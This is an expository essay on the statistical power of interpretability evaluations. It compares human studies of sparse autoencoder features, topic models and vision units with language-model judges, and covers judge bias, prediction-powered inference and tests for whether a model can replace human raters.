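*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a four-option intruder test to compare rival methods on seven text tasks. The test covered every concept from each method, and three of the 42 people recruited through Prolific answered each question. With 20 concepts per task, a mean accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of 0.30, such a design could detect a difference of 7 percentage points in accuracy between the exact lists of concepts tested. The minimum would be about 12 points if the concepts were treated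 as a sample of those each method can find.

### Topics that only the automatic score could separate

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) used a power analysis to choose the number of raters for *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*. They had surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and found that the papers relied on automatic scores and none included a systematic human evaluation. The most common score, NPMI, is high when a topic's main words often appear near each other in a large collection of text.

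Hoyle and colleagues compared a classical topic model with two neural ones, D-VAE and ETM. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from the *New York Times*. D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and the classical model came second. On Wikipedia, D-VAE averaged 0.256 and the classical model 0.156 over the five main words of each topic.

Human judgments ranked the models less clearly. People found the intruder among six words 70% to 80% of the time for all three models. D-VAE did better than the classical model on the intruder test but worse when people rated how closely the words were related. One reason may be that D-VAE's topics contain rarer words. People said they knew the words in about 70% of cases for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other models, and D-VAE's scores rose when the researchers removed answers from people who didn't know the words.

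The researchers also checked how often automatic scores show differences that human judgments don't. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150, treated each set as the output of a different model, and tested the difference using both automatic scores and human judgments. Even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human judgments.

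The human comparison was sensitive enough to detect a fairly modest difference between these particular lists of topics. Hoyle and colleagues simulated studies in which half the topics were coherent, and workers found the intruder 85% of the time in coherent topics and guessed in the rest. On these assumptions, 15 workers per topic give just over 90% power to detect a difference of five coherent topics out of 50 between two models. The eight workers in Chang and colleagues' original study would give about 65%.

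But the simulation includes only the noise in people's answers, not the variation from the choice of topics. If the same two accuracies apply and the average is 75%, accuracy varies across topics with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The minimum detectable difference on the intruder test is then 5 points for these 50 topics, but about 15 points if we allow for another training run producing different topics. More workers per topic would hardly lower the 15-point figure.

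### The designs side by side

Human studies of features in 2026 have been small too. *C²R* (2026) proposes a change to SAE training meant to stop one concept from being split across several features. To check a language model's scores against human ones, three annotators predicted when 30 features would be active. The features came from SAEs trained with and without the change, but the test was not meant to compare the SAEs. If half the features came from each kind of SAE and they varied as much as those in the running example, a comparison could detect only differences of about 31 points or more.

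*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three ways of generating images that illustrate a feature. Four people and two language models rated the images for 100 random SAE features without knowing which method had produced them. All three methods illustrated the same features, so a paired analysis is possible. If every person rated every feature, the minimum detectable difference is 2.80/√100, or 0.28 standard deviations of the paired differences. The new method, EnergyDPS, received the highest scores. Four people is a small sample for a claim about raters in general, and a t-test on EnergyDPS's lead in each person's ratings would need a t value above 3.18.

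| Study | Features per method × judgments of each | Human raters | Test | Result | Minimum detectable difference | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 84 × 30 | 63 per network | Conover, with Holm's correction | Few of 36 pairs significant | 7 points, or 10 for all pairs | Standard deviation of 0.15 between units |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 171 × 1, in pairs | 5 and 7 | One-sided Wilcoxon | Lead of 0.13 out of 2, p = 0.060 | 0.22 out of 2 | Standard error from the published interval |
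| *Jumping Ahead* | 135 × 1 | 5 | None, intervals only | Similar ratings | 0.25 out of 2 | Ratings vary as in the Gated SAE study |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 15 × 30 | 30 | Comparison of averages | 99% and 97% | 6 points | Standard deviation of 0.05 between concepts |
| Hoyle and colleagues, intruder test | 50 × 15 or more | At least 15 per topic | One-sided test of proportions | All models between 70% and 80% | 5 points for these topics, 15 for others like them | Standard deviation of 0.24 between topics |
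| *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* | 100 × 4, same features | 4 | Comparison of average scores | EnergyDPS highest | 0.28 standard deviations of the paired differences | Every person rated every feature |

A 7-point difference on the two-option test of Zimmermann and colleagues corresponds to about 11 points on a five-option test, because the chance levels differ. No design that samples features or topics from a larger set could reliably have detected a difference as small as the one between A and B.

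Human evaluations of news summaries have a similar problem. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), they typically use 50 to 100 texts, which gives 80% power only when two systems differ by more than 5 points on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. When systems differ by 1 to 2 points, power is about 20% with 100 texts and about 50% with 500.

### Why small studies that reach significance exaggerate

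With only 50 features per SAE, a significant result in favour of B has to overstate B's lead over A. Card and colleagues give a similar example, in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A study of 25 people finds a significant preference only about 30% of the time. In the studies that do, 76% of participants prefer that system on average, so its lead over an even split appears 1.7 times as large as it really is.

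One result in the Gated SAE study may be exaggerated in this way. An appendix breaks down the overall lead of 0.13 by the part of the network the researchers trained the SAEs on.

| Part of the network | Lead of Gated SAEs | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

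Suppose the true lead of Gated SAEs were 0.13 in every row. Each row contains 57 pairs, a third of the total, and the interval for MLP outputs implies a standard error of about 0.137. An observed lead is significant only if it exceeds 1.645 × 0.137, or 0.23. A study of this size would reach that threshold 24% of the time, and the average observed lead in the studies that reached it would be 0.31, or 2.4 times the true lead.

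If the true lead were 0.13 in all three rows, only roughly 6% of studies would show a lead of at least 0.40 in one or more of them. A separate test also found that the lead differed between parts of the network, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Gated SAEs may therefore have a real advantage on MLP outputs, but probably one smaller than 0.40.

The researchers treated the overall result as the main one and called it inconclusive. If they had studied only MLP outputs, the same ratings would have supported a claim of a difference equivalent to changing 20 of every 100 features from "No" to "Yes". Another team that assumed a true lead of 0.40 would plan a replication with about 52 pairs, but would need about 208 if the true lead were 0.20.

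### When a small study is enough

Small studies can still detect large differences. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the average rating was 52.8 for random SAE features and 32.6 for random neurons, a difference of about 20 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30, a study needs only about 35 features and 35 neurons, with one rating each, to detect a difference of that size.

When the true difference is this large, significant results also exaggerate it only slightly. Around 80% of such studies would reach significance, and the average difference in those would be about 23 points instead of 20. Even three raters could be enough. If the lead varied between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average lead of 20 points would give a t value of 6.9, well above the 4.3 required for significance with three raters.

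An even clearer case comes from research on word vectors, where the majority answer was right for 68% of SPINE's dimensions but only 23% of the original GloVe ones. The study tested 300 dimensions of each, but about 16 would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Bricken and colleagues could also expect a large difference in their blind comparison of SAE features with neurons, so one rater's judgments were more informative than they would be for two similar SAEs.

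A study can be large enough to support one claim but too small to support another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also reports that features in the circuit for grammatical agreement received an average rating of 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random features. With the same standard deviation of 30, detecting that difference takes about 160 features of each kind. Even a large difference can be misleading if the raters are unrepresentative. The paper acknowledges that the choice of annotators influenced the results, and that a random sample of people would probably have given more varied ratings.

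## Can language models supply some of the judgments?

A language model can judge thousands of features, far more than a human study can cover. If a model judged 10,000 features from each of SAEs A and B once, and its answers varied as much as people's, the minimum detectable difference would be about 2 points. With 50 features per SAE and ten human judgments of each feature, the minimum is 18 points.

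*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual way to score features with language models. A language model writes an explanation of a feature from inputs that activate it, and a model then uses the explanation to predict which new inputs will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's score. Delphi, a scoring system from the research group EleutherAI, costs about 150 times less than OpenAI's earlier system.

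Researchers don't always use this advantage. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used GPT-4o to score only 100 features per SAE method. If those features varied as much as the ones in the running example, the minimum detectable difference would be 12 points even with a judge that made no random errors.

### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Let a model's bias for a method be its average score for that method's features minus the average human score for the same features. Then

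B's lead according to the model = B's lead according to people + (bias for B − bias for A)

The two biases cancel only if they are equal. Otherwise, judging more features makes the estimate more precise without removing the error. The biases could differ if A has more features for foreign languages and programming, which the model can read and most raters can't.

| | SAE A | SAE B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
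| People | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Model | 72% | 66% | −6 points |
| Bias | 7 points | −4 points | −11 points |

The model gives the wrong SAE a higher average score, but this barely lowers its correlation with human scores. Suppose the model's scores correlate with human scores at 0.83 within each SAE, as Claude's did in Paulo and Belrose's study, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The correlation over all the features together is then 0.81, compared with 0.83 if the model had no bias. Even with 1,000 features, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.01, so a study could easily miss the difference. The bias has little effect because correlation mostly reflects the large differences between features, whereas a comparison of methods depends on a difference of a few points between their average scores.

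*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an automatic score that favours one method. A "lens" translates directions inside a language model into lists of words, and the score measures how well the words form a coherent category. The new lens scored higher than an older one, but it also scored higher on randomly generated matrices, which contain nothing to interpret. Comparing the raw scores would therefore have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

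In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that repeated judgments from the same model add little when their errors are correlated. They also point out that switching judges can change the scores even if the material stays the same. Scores that last year's model gave to one set of material are therefore not comparable with scores that this year's model gave to another.

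### How 97.3% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict, from a written explanation of a feature, which of 15 new snippets would activate it. To check the model's judgments, three annotators each explained 30 features themselves and did the same prediction task, making 450 predictions each.

The three annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average, and the lowest match rate was 96.7%. Their per-feature scores agreed much less closely with the model's, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 (0.74 on average).

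The match rate counts individual predictions, most of which were easy. In the published example, the feature is active on words for round shapes. Six of the 15 snippets contain "round" or "circular", and the other nine have nothing to do with shapes.

The correlation compares scores for whole features, and most features scored close to 100%. The people and the model disagreed on 36 of 1,350 predictions, or 0.4 per feature. In each disagreement, one was right and the other wrong, which changes the difference between their scores for that feature by one fifteenth, or 6.7 percentage points. If the disagreements were scattered at random, a correlation of 0.74 implies that the scores had a standard deviation of only about 6 points across features. When scores vary so little, a few disagreements lower the correlation a lot. With the same number of disagreements and a standard deviation of 20 points,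 the correlation would be 0.98.

So a correlation of 0.74 doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5-mini is a poor judge. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 30 features its 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.87.

Neither figure shows whether the judge treats different SAEs equally. The 30 features came from Batch TopK SAEs, a standard type, and from Batch TopK SAEs trained with the proposed change. In the main results, GPT-5-mini gave these two types average scores of 92.1% and 92.4%. If each type supplied 15 of the 30 features, a single disagreement would change that type's average by 0.4 points, more than the 0.3-point difference between them.

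Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5, which ranked all five SAE types in the same order. This suggests that the choice between these two judges matters little, but models from one company may well share preferences. The order also seems to be partly luck. When the researchers trained four of the types five times each, the averages were all between 93.0% and 93.1%. They claim only that the change doesn't significantly affect interpretability, and GPT-5-mini's scores are consistent with that.

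### A rule that does as well as the judge

In the study of the protein network Boltz-1, a rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted scored about 2 points higher than the language model (95% interval 0.6 to 3.5). Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as passing if the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the intruder in at least half of the feature's trials. Of the 17 features that passed, 16 would also have passed if the rule had replaced the judge.

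In a comparison of methods, one that produced many features for single amino acids would score well with this judge, but one that found features for functional sites might not, because such a feature can highlight several different amino acids. One feature for zinc-binding sites failed with 42%, although annotations of known binding sites supported its description. Responding to one amino acid is also a legitimate form of coherence, and the judge may have relied on it partly because the prompt instructed it to start there. People might have done the same, but nobody gave them the test.

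The judge's accuracy in this study also depended heavily on how long its replies could be. On 20 control features with known answers, it was right 17% of the time with a limit of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 97% of the time with a limit of 512. Without the controls, the researchers could have concluded from the 16-token result that the features were incoherent.

### Automated psychophysics

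In vision, a measure of image similarity can replace the rater. Klindt and colleagues did this for the two-alternative test in the 2023 comparison of image networks, which had cost $12,000 to run with people. Their program compared the test's two photographs with the nine images that activate a unit most strongly and chose the one most similar to any of them. Its agreement with people's choices was at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did best on the early layers of a ResNet-50 and worse on later ones, where units tend to respond to more abstract patterns.

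Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), improved on this with DreamSim, a newer similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgments. For each photograph, the program calculates D, its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of a correct answer is then

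p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(D₊ − D₋)))

where D₊ belongs to the photograph that really activates the unit and D₋ to the other one. The constant α sets how quickly p rises with the difference, and the researchers chose it using 5% of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

These scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 across units. The researchers estimate the noise ceiling at 0.82, which would leave almost no room for improvement. If the standard deviation between units were 0.15, as in the earlier pilot study, the ceiling would be about 0.91.

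They also tested the score on new units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks and gave them to 236 people on Mechanical Turk. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, because they computed the scores before anyone had judged the units.

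When the researchers averaged the scores over all the units in each condition, the correlation with people's scores rose to 0.98. Even for LPIPS, an older similarity measure, it rose to at least 0.95, from only 0.50 for single units. Errors on single units cancel in an average, so a judge that scores single features poorly can still compare methods well if its errors don't favour one of them.

But the 0.98 correlation probably overstates how well the program compares networks. It covers 14 conditions from nine networks, because two networks were tested in several settings. People were right about 80% of the time for every network in the standard test, but the averages for the 14 conditions range from roughly 60% to 90%. Much of that range presumably comes from the settings with harder photographs. A program can get a high correlation by doing worse on harder trials, without detecting small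 differences between networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. They estimate that having people rate the same units would cost over a billion dollars. In a smaller exploratory analysis, they found no systematic difference between a network's ordinary units and the features of two kinds of SAE. They validated the score on ordinary units, so it could be biased differently for SAE features.

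In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose a similar approach for SAEs. Their program tries to pick out an intruder placed among the inputs that most strongly activate a feature, and a second version measures how many different concepts a set of features covers. The approach needs no written explanations, so it can handle patterns that are hard to put into words. In the published abstract, they call human experiments the gold standard but report no comparison with them.

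### Correcting the model with a human sample

Researchers can combine the two kinds of judge by having a model score many features and people score a random sample of them. Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to remove the model's bias. For the mean of one SAE, the estimator in Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), *PPI++*, comes to

estimate = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the average human score on n features, f̄_n is the model's average on the same n features, and f̄_N is its average on N other features. The term in brackets shows whether the human sample happened to contain easy or hard features, and λ sets how strongly to correct for that.

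In the example with the biased model, suppose people judge 200 features from each SAE, the model judges thousands more, and λ is 0.83.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Human average, 200 features | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| Model average, same 200 features | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Model average, thousands of other features | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Corrected estimate | 64.1% | 70.0% |

The model's judgments alone put A ahead by 6 points, while the human sample alone puts B ahead by 9. The corrected estimate puts B ahead by 5.9, close to its true lead of 5. The model's bias appears in both f̄_N and f̄_n, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

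For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. A poor choice of λ only makes it less precise. If N is very large, f̄_N is practically constant, so the variance is

(σ²_y − 2λ cov(y, f) + λ²σ²_f) / n

where σ²_y and σ²_f are the variances of the human and model scores. This is smallest when λ = cov(y, f)/σ²_f, the slope of a line that predicts human scores from the model's. The variance is then

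(1 − r²) × σ²_y / n

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. At best, the human sample therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.83 it falls to 31% of its original size, or about a third, and with 0.5 it falls only to 75%.

The relevant r is the correlation with the human scores actually collected, so it is lower when those scores are noisier. If r is 0.83 with ten human judgments per feature, it falls to 0.56 with one, because the noise ceiling is lower. The table shows how this affects the detection of B's 5-point lead.

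| Judgments per feature | Correlation with the model | Features per SAE, people only | Features per SAE, with the model | Human judgments per SAE, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1,430 | 980 | 980 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 740 | 290 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 650 | 200 | 2,000 |

Using a language model reduces the human work by more than two thirds when each feature gets ten judgments, but by less than a third when each gets one. Collecting one judgment per feature still requires the fewest human judgments in total.

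Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, are more pessimistic about using such corrections to evaluate language models. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, the correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. The proof doesn't apply directly to features, because an SAE doesn't answer questions that the judge might get wrong too, but it is still a good reason not to plan a study around the best case.

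The correction needs a separate random sample of features from each SAE, because the language model's bias can differ between SAEs and between especially clear features and average ones. Raters must also answer without a language model's help, since crowdworkers who consult one may reproduce the bias that the sample is meant to remove. Using a language model doesn't reduce the uncertainty from raters' preferences, so the smaller human sample still has to involve enough different people.

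Correcting a suspected bias without human data is risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favour long answers. On news summaries, people also tended to rate longer texts higher, and the correction made the best summaries harder to identify. Similarly, a model's preference for features that highlight a single word might be a bias, or people might share it.

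### May a model replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters altogether. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater, for example Carla.
2. For each item, check whether the model or Carla agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
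3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Carla, and the share on which Carla does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Carla's share minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of the model.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

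Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge 100 features. The model does better than Carla on 15 features and worse on 10, and they tie on 75. The model therefore does at least as well as Carla on 90% of the features, and Carla does at least as well as the model on 85%. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 5 points, so it isn't significant by itself. With ε at 10 points, the threshold drops to 75%. The model is 15 points, or three standard errors, above it and wins against Carla. Because of this allowance, a model slightly worse than the raters can also pass.

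Calderon and colleagues tried six language models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one of them passed with some version of the prompt. A standard procedure like this is better than declaring a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 "good enough", but a model that passes may still compare two SAEs unfairly, because the test measures how closely the model matches the raters overall. The model could match them well and still rate one SAE slightly too high.

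The test can also be too easy when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose each of the three raters says "Yes" to 95 of 100 features, and their "No" answers all fall on different features. On every feature, a program that always answers "Yes" would agree with any two raters at least as well as the third rater does, so it would pass without using any information about the features. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for such data.

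Their test compares the model with raters who judge many of the same items, which is inconvenient for crowdsourced studies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people judge different items. It tests whether agreement within a mixed group of people and a model is not much lower than agreement among people alone. About 100 items are often enough. The paper warns that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with people, and that passing means little if the people hardly agree with one another.

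An intruder test has a known correct answer, so it matters less whether the model resembles the raters. The model should find the intruder about as often as people do for each SAE's features, and the human sample for prediction-powered inference measures whether it does.

### Is human judgment only a proxy as well?

One objection to this checking is that researchers want features that help them predict what a network will do and repair it when it goes wrong, and human ratings don't measure this directly. People can find a feature perfectly coherent even if the network hardly uses it. On this view, correcting a language model's ratings until they agree with people's just replaces one imperfect measure with another.

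There are more direct measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour when they have the explanation. A second measure is how much more often they fix an error. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, and check whether the matching SAE features respond to the change. They found that larger dictionaries can do worse on this test, which doesn't require anyone to rate a feature.

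The objection holds for claims of usefulness. If a team says that B's features are better for finding errors in a network, it should measure how many errors people find with them. A coherence score, whether from a person or a model, is weak evidence for that claim. But a claim about coherence is about what people see in a feature's inputs. Human judgments measure this directly, though with noise, while a model's judgments are a proxy. Using annotated concepts doesn't remove the need for human judgment, because people chose the concepts and a feature can make sense without matching any of them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that matching labelled concepts and being interpretable to people don't necessarily coincide.

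A team may only need features that a language model can interpret, for instance because a model will do all the monitoring. That model's scores are then the right measure, but the team should describe the features as coherent to that model, not to people.

Researchers have more reason to keep asking people once they use automatic scores to design new methods. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that this could produce networks that score very well but remain hard for people to understand. A human check on older methods wouldn't reveal this problem, because those methods weren't designed to raise the score, so each new method needs its own human sample.
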